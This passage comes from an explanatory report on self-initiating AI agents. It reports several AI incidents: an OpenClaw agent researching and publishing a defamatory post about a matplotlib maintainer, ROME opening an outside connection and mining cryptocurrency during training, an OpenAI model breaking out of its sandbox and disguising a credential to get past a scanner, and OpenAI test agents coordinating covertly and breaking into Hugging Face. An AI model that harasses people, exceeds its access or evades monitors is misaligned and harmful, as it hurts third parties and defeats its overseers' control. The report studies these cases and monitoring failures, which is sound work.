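All of these figures are for a model that responds once and stops. If it opens an inbox, reads a message and drafts an answer, it needs several calls, and the scaffold resends the accumulated text with each one. *Humans Welcome to Observe* mentions a user who reported spending $300 in two days on what he had thought were "fairly basic tasks". At the assumed prices, heartbeats would account for less than a tenth of that $150 a day, even with a full history. Most of the cost of an always-on agent therefore probably comes from the work it does after it wakes.

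The model doesn't have to be powerful either. The documentation suggests running heartbeats on a cheaper model, such as a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). A model that small can run on an ordinary home computer, with no charge per token. It would start on time, but it would be poor at judging which emails are urgent. This supports the view that it is easy to make an AI system start on its own, and that the system's competence limits how useful this is.

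### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing graphs, with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh gives the main account of what happened in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

The agent had submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it was responding to a request labelled "Good first issue". Maintainers reserve such requests so that new programmers can practise on something useful. Shambaugh explained in a follow-up post that he had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and testing it than he would have spent making the change. Matplotlib also requires every contribution to involve a person who understands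 the code. Shambaugh closed the agent's submission and regarded the decision as routine. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having.

The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words that attributed his decision to prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It published the post on its blog and linked to it from the discussion on GitHub. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". It later apologised but continued to submit code to other projects.

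Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link to its blog and had not read his account or the full discussion.

### What the operator had told the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of a later post by Shambaugh, includes long extracts from the operator's statement. The database is a public archive of harm involving AI.

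The operator had told the agent to act as an "autonomous scientific coder" that would find bugs in scientific open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions of itself and responding to comments. OpenClaw treats such scheduled jobs as separate from the heartbeat, which the operator does not mention in their account. The agent also had instructions to write a blog, which let the operator follow its work without receiving messages. When it did report a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

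OpenClaw agents also have a file called SOUL.md, in which the user describes the agent's personality. The version the operator published describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contains instructions to hold strong opinions, push back when right and not let people intimidate it. It also has rules against nasty behaviour and leaking private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since people who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get past its safety training.

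The operator says nobody asked for the attack, and denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile or reading the post before it appeared. Between these two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest of the statement and is probably missing a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator has not explained why the agent was still running six days after the attack.

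If this account is true, the agent had permission to blog and answer comments without asking first, but nobody told it to investigate a particular person and publish accusations against him.

### What remains unknown about human involvement

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target, but he set out the evidence for each.

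The agent's schedule is part of the evidence for autonomy. In another post copied by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The agent also researched and wrote posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have. The operator's own statement, in contrast, rambles, contains spelling mistakes and uses a different style of apostrophe from the agent's posts.

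This is strong evidence that software wrote the text, but much weaker evidence that no person suggested it. The operator could have sent the agent a single line at any time during those 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Outsiders have no log of the operator's messages and cannot verify that the published SOUL.md is complete or genuine. When *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a post on Schneier's security blog, drew attention to the case, a reader named Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The operator's disclosures answer only part of that objection.

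Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the agent's apology. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* treated it as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent. Shambaugh counted it as evidence against deliberate trolling, because a troll would have had little reason to apologise and stop after one attack. The apology also fits the operator's story, since a person who belatedly asks the agent to behave more professionally is monitoring it, though not closely.

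Another reason for caution is that people may be behind some of what OpenClaw agents appear to do on their own. Many of these agents, including Rathbun, spent time on Moltbook, a social network that only AI agents are supposed to post on. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that people posing as bots were behind 54% of the site's activity, though he was unsure whether they wrote the posts themselves or prompted agents to write them. Within two days of the site's launch, one agent had announced a revelation and founded a religion, and 64 others had become its "prophets". This looked like machines inventing purposes for themselves, but it may have been partly the work of people.

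The origin of the agent's personality is also uncertain, because without a history of its SOUL.md file, nobody can tell which of the combative lines the agent wrote. The standard SOUL.md that comes with OpenClaw invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech entered Rathbun's version. Shambaugh thought some passages read like a person's writing and others like a model's. His best guess was that the operator wrote several lines, the agent added or changed others, and nobody watched closely.

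### Self-initiation or a scheduled prompt

Everything OpenClaw does can be described as a response to a prompt. A person installs it, the developers wrote the heartbeat text, and the model receives that text as if a user had just typed it. Rathbun had reminders because its operator told it to create them. It also spent much of its time reacting to other people. Shambaugh plotted its activity by time of day and thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were active. The attack followed an event, the closing of the contribution. Under Ferreira's strict standard, an agent is still reactive if a schedule or an event triggers it, so neither the heartbeat nor Rathbun's reminders would count as self-initiation.

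That description is accurate about how each burst of work begins, but it leaves out how the agent chooses what to do. A user who schedules a weather report for seven every morning has chosen the activity in advance, whereas an instruction to "find bugs in scientific software and respond to comments" leaves most of the choice to the agent. None of the instructions that the operator disclosed mentions matplotlib or Shambaugh. The agent picked the project and decided how to respond to the closure. The operator could not have had that response in mind when setting up the agent, because the dispute did not yet exist.

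By the broader definition, the heartbeat counts as self-initiation, but it is a mild case because its default text limits the model to a list that the user can read and edit. Rathbun is a stronger case if the operator's account is true, because it managed its own reminders and worked for days under a very general instruction. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, the post shows only that a person used an agent to harass someone, although the agent's ordinary work on its reminders would still be self-initiated.

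Self-initiation explains why the agent was working at that hour, but not why it made the attack. The same agent could have written the same post if someone had asked it to get one contribution accepted. The attack is better classed as an unrequested action. There is little sign that the agent chose its own goal, because it was still trying to get its code accepted, as the operator had asked. Its edits to its own SOUL.md could change that judgement, but nobody outside has seen a record of them.

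It matters that a person set the timer mainly because whoever switched the agent on can be held responsible for it. But Shambaugh found that outsiders had no practical way to identify that person. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no proof of identity, which would make any law requiring operators to register their agents hard to enforce.

### Commercial assistants that start work unasked

Companies now sell assistants that work similarly, including ChatGPT Pulse, Claude Duet, and Duet's rivals Dots and Muse. They differ from OpenClaw mainly in who can restrain the agent. Anthropic built Duet to ask before it takes a step such as sending a message, whereas Rathbun's operator could tell the agent not to ask.

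Nobody can switch OpenClaw off for everyone, the way a company can with an assistant it hosts. Shambaugh pointed out that the software is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. The companies that supply the models can cut off users, and during OpenClaw's early growth Anthropic suspended accounts that used Claude through it. But Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and a user who runs a model on their own machine doesn't need a provider.

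Asking for permission helps only if the user considers the request. Under a rule like Duet's, Rathbun would have had to ask before posting on GitHub with the link to its attack. Its operator, who was answering such questions in five to ten words, might well have approved the post without reading it.

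## Agents that were given no task

OpenClaw's heartbeat gives a model a list of duties each time it runs. Some researchers have instead left agents running without duties to see what they would do, which tests more directly whether a system can choose its own goals. The earliest of these experiments used programs much simpler than language models.

### Curiosity as a reward

In reinforcement learning, developers usually tie the reward to a task, such as scoring points in a game. With intrinsic motivation, the system computes the reward from its own experience, for example from how surprising an event is. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to build curiosity and boredom into programs.

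Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, defined curiosity as the error in an agent's prediction of what its own actions will do. A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the idea on many games at once. Their reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state:

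$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the state the agent predicted and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that followed, each a list of numbers that summarises what is on the screen. The agent learns to predict while it learns to act, so a place stops giving it reward once it becomes familiar.

Suppose two numbers describe a small world, one giving the agent's position and the other showing whether a door is shut (0) or open (1). The agent starts at position 2 and takes two steps.

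1. It walks forward, which it has done many times. It predicts (2.9, 0) and the result is (3, 0), so the reward is (2.9 − 3)² + (0 − 0)² = 0.01.
2. It pushes the door for the first time. It predicts (3, 0.1) and the result is (3, 1), so the reward is (3 − 3)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

The agent learns that pushing the door earns a high reward. After enough pushes, it predicts (3, 0.9), the reward drops to 0.01, and it has no more reason to push the door than to walk.

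Suppose a television replaces the door, and it switches at random between two channels, 0 and 1, whenever the agent presses a button. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every press gives a reward of 0.25. That is 25 times the reward from the familiar door, and it never falls. An agent that maximises this reward may therefore stay in front of the television indefinitely.

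Burda and colleagues put this "noisy television" in a maze where the agent also earned a reward for reaching the last room. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the room every time, while agents without curiosity never found it. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still reached the room consistently after long training.

One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for its prediction errors. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research agenda without experiments, adopts this idea, which Schmidhuber proposed earlier. The agent then gets no reward from the television, because its error is 0.25 before and after each press, but it gets rewards from the door for as long as it is still learning about it.

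In the 2018 study, researchers trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the score and even the signal that a game had ended. One version of the agent still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curiosity-driven agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

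In some games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in other games because designers guide players by showing them new things, so seeking novelty often raises the score. Some of the agents' apparent skill therefore came from the design of the games.

These agents show that a system can pick its own targets with almost no general capability, but every target served a permanent aim, seeking novelty, that people had written as a formula. The programmers had supplied something like what Jebari and Lundborg call a productive desire, since novelty can direct behaviour in many contexts. Knowing the formula did not make the behaviour easy to predict, and Burda and colleagues called the agents' success at the games unexpected.

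### Voyager and "functional free will"

An agent built on a language model can state its next goal in words. Voyager, released in 2023, plays Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and build. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager as following a "prompted automatic curriculum" and saving programs that have worked to reuse later. The developers prompt the model to propose each next goal. It might propose making a pickaxe, write the code, check the result and save the code.

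The philosopher Frank Martela argues that this is enough for a kind of free will. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reproduces his abstract, in which the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An entity has free will if it acts on intentions, has genuine alternatives and controls its actions.
2. To decide whether it has "functional" free will, observers ask whether they must assume these three things in order to understand and predict its behaviour.
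3. The only workable explanation of what Voyager does assumes that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.
4. Voyager therefore has functional free will.

Martela draws the same conclusion about Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He says functional free will does not require consciousness or any exception to physical causation.

Even if the argument is sound, it addresses whether a system has goals, not who set them. The drone passes the test, although somebody presumably chose its victims. A chess program arguably passes too, because its opponent does best to assume that it wants to win and is choosing among moves. Voyager can therefore have functional free will without having chosen its goals in any strong sense.

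Martela also suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent, though he accepts that free will alone is not enough for this. Voyager's developers asked the model to generate goals, which is a reason to hold the developers responsible for much of what follows.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes another agent that sets its own tasks. The agent could follow complicated instructions and solve problems it had set itself, but it tended to propose similar tasks repeatedly, and its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

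### Szeider's experiment

Voyager is instructed to propose goals for a game. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no game either. He did 18 runs, three with each of six models: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI.

Each run consisted of ten cycles. In every cycle the model could think, store notes in a memory, search or delete them, and send a message to a human operator. It ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, which the scaffold used to start the next one. The operator answered messages but generally did not begin conversations. The agents had no web access and could not run code. The scaffold could warn an agent that its reflections had become repetitive, though this rarely happened in such short runs.

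Szeider sorted the runs into three groups by behaviour. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One o3 agent started with ant colonies, which find good routes by following chemical trails. It proposed a "negative" trail that would steer ants away from bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to simulate it. It could not run the program, but it found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

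In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. It read its own notes first, so the prediction was wrong. It then planned a new experiment in which it would predict only the type of action.

In the other seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. One Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship after all its planks are replaced. It went on to theories of consciousness and, after the operator mentioned being mortal, ended by reflecting on finitude.

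The kind of behaviour depended strongly on the model:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Average messages to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Three of the six models behaved the same way in all three runs. Shuffling the 18 labels at random would give each model about a 9% chance of three matching labels, or about 0.5 such models on average. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, though three runs per model is a small sample and the categories are Szeider's own.

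No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents could only store notes and write to the operator.

Szeider also had each model take over all 18 histories and rate its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a person's). GPT-5, o3 and Grok gave their own histories a 1, while Sonnet and Gemini gave theirs an average of 8.3. The same history could receive anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it. An agent's statements about its inner life are therefore poor evidence of what it wants.

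Szeider attributes the behaviour to the models reproducing patterns from the human writing in their training data. He does not claim that they are conscious or self-aware.

### How much the set-up contributed

In his lecture on the experiment, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) said it had no task, goal or audience, so "whatever emerges comes from the model". This is hard to accept because he told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that all activity had to originate from it, and that it had to choose what to explore. An agent that started a project or examined itself was therefore following its instructions.

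The operator was also watching the agents and responding to them. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to observe what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate, and later approved the agent's definition of emergence. One Opus agent wrote in its first cycle that it was "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter", so it had recognised that it was in an experiment and may have produced what such an experiment seemed to call for.

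The instructions were the same for every model, however, so they cannot explain why GPT-5 always built things and Opus always philosophised. That difference must come from the models, most likely from how their developers trained them.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In 2025, Anthropic reported on conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 that had been given no task. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), in at least 90% of these conversations the instances moved from discussing philosophy to expressing gratitude to each other, and then to exchanging symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

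Ko and Geiping mention a possible cause. Each instance may return a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and the effect compounds. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message. This explanation doesn't require either instance to want bliss, just as a ball can roll to the bottom of a bowl without having a goal.

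Other models also settle into characteristic states. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and compared how the conversations ended. Whatever the topic, each model's final replies were similar in content and style, and distinct from those of other models. This still happened when the researchers assigned neutral roles instead of supporter and opponent.

Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual ending. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached it within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which dialogues counted as spiritual, so the result depends partly on how one model classifies them.

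### Later experiments with idle agents

Nobody seems to have repeated Szeider's experiment exactly, but two studies from late 2026 come close and reach very different results.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models into simulated public offices. One office, for example, was planning hospital staffing, and its files contained gaps and pending decisions. The researchers ran 2,400 trials of up to 50 turns each. In three quarters of the trials, the agent received an open-ended instruction such as "Do what you want."

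The agents read the files in 97% of these open-ended runs, but in 80% they wrote nothing and carried on until the turns or the time ran out. Much of their activity was rereading files. They produced a document or gave themselves a task in only 19% of runs, compared with 86% when the instruction was to write a summary. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one. In a real office, some of the agents counted as idle might have asked.

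Results varied more between models than between instructions. In the open-ended runs, Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of them. However, more than half of all Apertus's open-ended runs yielded only empty or generic files, so its high rate was not a sign of purposeful work.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model that appears in both this study and Szeider's. It was active in all three of Szeider's runs, but in this study it produced something in only 32% of its runs in the simulated offices and 11% in a nearly empty workspace. Szeider counted reflection alone as activity, which explains some of the gap. His instructions also told the agent to choose something to explore, unlike a bare "Do what you want."

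Cloos and colleagues found much livelier behaviour. They connected Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left 13 separate agents there for 30 hours each. The agents built towers and drew patterns on the ground, and one spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. They also invented versions of basketball and bowling and tested the island's physics.

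The agents also learned from this by writing notes. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to build as many five-block towers as they could in an hour. Eight of the 13 built more than two, compared with two of 13 new agents. Six agents had discovered that an object thrown mid-jump flies much higher, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed.

A SOUL.md file modelled on OpenClaw's had described these agents as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues deleted the file and shortened the other instructions for five further agents, but saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the underlying model had a larger effect. With the original instructions, agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes.

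Like OpenClaw's agents, these agents relied on ordinary software to keep starting them. The model often ended its turn and waited for a user, so the scaffold replied automatically with "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." After a few hours in a single session, agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers restarted them every hour.

Instructions can also discourage activity. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents living alongside one another, found that self-initiated activity stayed low. OpenClaw's default text included the line "You have no independent goals" and encouraged the agents to stay silent when idle.

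### Choosing a goal or continuing a pattern

A language model's training text includes stories about machines that become conscious and wonder what they are, as well as many project plans. An agent that is told it is free might therefore imitate either kind of text without having a goal.

The two explanations overlap, because a goal that a model learned from its training text would still be a goal. The agent's later behavior can help distinguish them. An agent that has chosen a goal should return to it after an interruption, try another method when one fails, and pass up easier activities to pursue it. If the agent is only continuing a pattern, its apparent goal should change whenever its input text changes.

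Several results favour the second explanation, at least for particular projects. The 13 island agents used the same model and started from the same position, but they spent their time very differently. One drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, choosing each one by reading its list of earlier figures and picking something missing. This habit depended on the agent's accumulated notes. At least one other agent also began laying out a different pattern every hour, but only in the second half of its run, after trying climbing, bowling and experiments. In Szeider's runs, GPT-5 always chose a project, but the project varied between runs.

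The general kind of activity stays constant and seems to come from training. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which models could rewrite their own standing instructions. When the models could make any change, 15 of 18 runs settled on a stable text, and the models mostly restated values they already had. None adopted an openly harmful goal.

Different training can produce much worse answers. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that some models made misaligned by further training answered "World Domination" or "Self-Preservation" when asked what goal they would pursue if no one controlled them. The models took no action, but an agent that acted on such an answer could do real damage whether or not it had a goal in any deeper sense.

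Evidence also suggests that current agents lack the curiosity that drove the 2018 programs. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers left complete solutions where agents working on assigned tasks would come across them. The agents often noted that a solution existed and moved on without looking at it. They could use the same information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so they lacked the impulse to investigate.

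Three further experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would run fresh copies of one model in settings that share no wording, such as an invitation to explore, a bare command line and a warehouse's night log. If the same specific aim appeared in all of them, the setting could not be its source. If the agent discussed philosophy after the invitation and counted stock after the log, it would probably be continuing whatever text it had received.

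The second would let an agent settle on a project and then make that project harder to pursue. Researchers could block the agent's usual method, limit its remaining actions and offer it something easier to do. If the agent kept finding ways back to the project, even after the researchers reworded its instructions, it would be behaving as if it had a goal. The goal might exist only in the agent's notes, since the model does not change between sessions, but it would still guide what the agent did.

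The third would test Szeider's explanation by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that one would see no writing about machines reflecting on themselves. If both philosophised when left alone, that writing could not be the cause. If only the copy trained on that writing did, his explanation would be much stronger.

The first two experiments need only existing models. Cloos and colleagues estimate that access to the models for all their runs cost about $8,000, which a university group could afford. The third would require training a large model twice, and few organisations outside the major AI companies could pay for that.

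## Unrequested actions that surprised the developers: ROME and OpenAI's agents

The idle agents in the experiments of Szeider and of Cloos and colleagues built towers, wrote philosophy or did nothing. The agents that have most alarmed their developers took unrequested actions during assigned tasks. OpenAI and the team that trained ROME, a fairly small programming model, have described such cases in some detail.

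### ROME and the firewall alerts

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME and described it in *Let It Flow* (2025). ROME is an agent that works at a computer's command line, where it writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes. The last stage of its training was reinforcement learning, in which the team gave ROME programming tasks and rewarded it when its work passed automatic tests.

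The team expected each attempt to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with its own limits on network access. If an agent crashed or damaged its files, it would harm only that sandbox.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and it saw in the logs that the agent had started these actions.

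In the case the team found most striking, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The agent's task instructions did not include either action, and it did not need them to complete its work.

The firewall alerted the team, but they did not find the cause until later. The delay spanned more than one training run, but its length is unknown because *Let It Flow* gives no dates.

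The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools during reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is one that helps to achieve some other aim, so the term is hard to apply to the mining, because digital money does not help a program pass its tests. A simpler possible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model try many different actions, and a reward that depends only on the tests does not discourage side activities that leave the result unchanged. ROME had also learned from about a million code repositories, which may well have included mining software. This explanation is a guess, and the full logs of a few mining episodes would do more than argument to settle it.

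Nothing in the team's account suggests that ROME had a lasting goal of getting rich. The violations were intermittent and followed no clear pattern in time, whereas an agent determined to mine would presumably have done so whenever it could.

The team collected the logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to respect limits, and behaviour that people could not inspect or trust. It then built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. It paired these tasks with examples of safe solutions and used them in later training.

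### How little computation ROME needed

Developers can estimate the computation used to train a language model with a common approximation:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), *N* is the number of parameters active for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

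According to *Let It Flow*, ROME has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token. The team started from Qwen3, an existing model, and trained it further on about 500 billion tokens of code tasks and general text, and then on about 300 billion tokens of recorded agent behaviour. The additional training therefore took about

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{11}) = 1.44 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

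Assuming a modern AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this is about 10,000 hours of work for one chip, or a little over four days for a hundred chips.

This figure excludes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the original training of Qwen3. By the same formula, each trillion tokens in Qwen3's original training would add 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Even with 50 trillion tokens, the total would be about 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A law that applied only above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore not cover ROME unless the reinforcement learning had used more than ten times as much computation as everything else.

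ROME was not generally capable either. It solved about 25% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, although it did better than many models of its size. It still created a security problem that brought its developers together early in the morning. To do this, it needed skill with code and networks, access to powerful computers and a gap in the restrictions around it.

### A model that kept trying

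OpenAI published its first detailed account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), on 20 July. It describes what happened when the company gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they came up against a restriction, but the new model often looked for a way round it.

In one internal test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and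 six successive record-breaking entries cited it.

The model had conflicting instructions in this case, so it did not invent the goal of publishing. Earlier models had the same conflict but gave up on publishing when the sandbox stopped them. The new model kept trying and had the skill to succeed.

In another case, which involved no such conflict, the model was working on a problem for which other systems had submitted successful solutions. It tried to obtain those private solutions. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential and told the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable by itself while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

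OpenAI's tests before internal release had not detected this behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to access other employees' machines for no good reason.

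OpenAI credits limited, monitored use with revealing the problems, but does not say how long each one went unnoticed. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. On the day it published this, it found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into another company. The two findings are compatible because the first concerned a monitored model in everyday use, while the test agents ran with reduced safeguards.

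### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main model involved was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

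OpenAI expected each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet. However, agents left messages for one another in an internal system for distributing software. They also found ways onto the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so no more than a few per cent of them took part. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

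The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security-monitoring tool. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

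### Why OpenAI took so long to notice

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The sequence below draws on three sources. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates after the attack, METR covers late June to mid-July, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the first signs.

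| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees models reach the open internet from their sandbox |
| June | An alert fails to stop the evaluation |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the internal software system |
| 4 to 6 July | Agent traffic causes an outage, and OpenAI investigates and replaces the system, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves the restart of experiments |
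| 8 July | Agents begin using new message boards |
| 11 July | Agents begin the attack on Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
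| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face cut off the agents two days after the attack began. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own tests. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw models reaching the internet.

The table also shows that people saw parts of the problem but not the whole. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. They repaired the failed software system, and two days after the replacement went in, agents in a new set of tests were exchanging messages again.

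Alibaba's team made a similar mistake when it looked for an intruder or a network fault before considering the model. In both cases, the first effective warning came from ordinary security equipment or from the victim, and the people running the training or evaluation had to connect it to an agent. Security staff usually have good reason to suspect outsiders first, but doing so delays them when the source is their own company's experiment.

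OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident. If so, the company could have noticed sooner, but it was not using those guardrails where it ran its least restrained models. The incident would then be a failure of monitoring rather than proof that nobody could have caught the agents. But the claim is OpenAI's own, and METR's investigation did not assess the company's safeguards.

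### Whether the agents had goals of their own

The first public explanation was that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers and might not have regarded this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

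METR later read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, with much help from AI systems, and reached a different conclusion about the motive:

1. Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task. ExploitGym's makers had included such tasks by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether someone can exploit a particular flaw.
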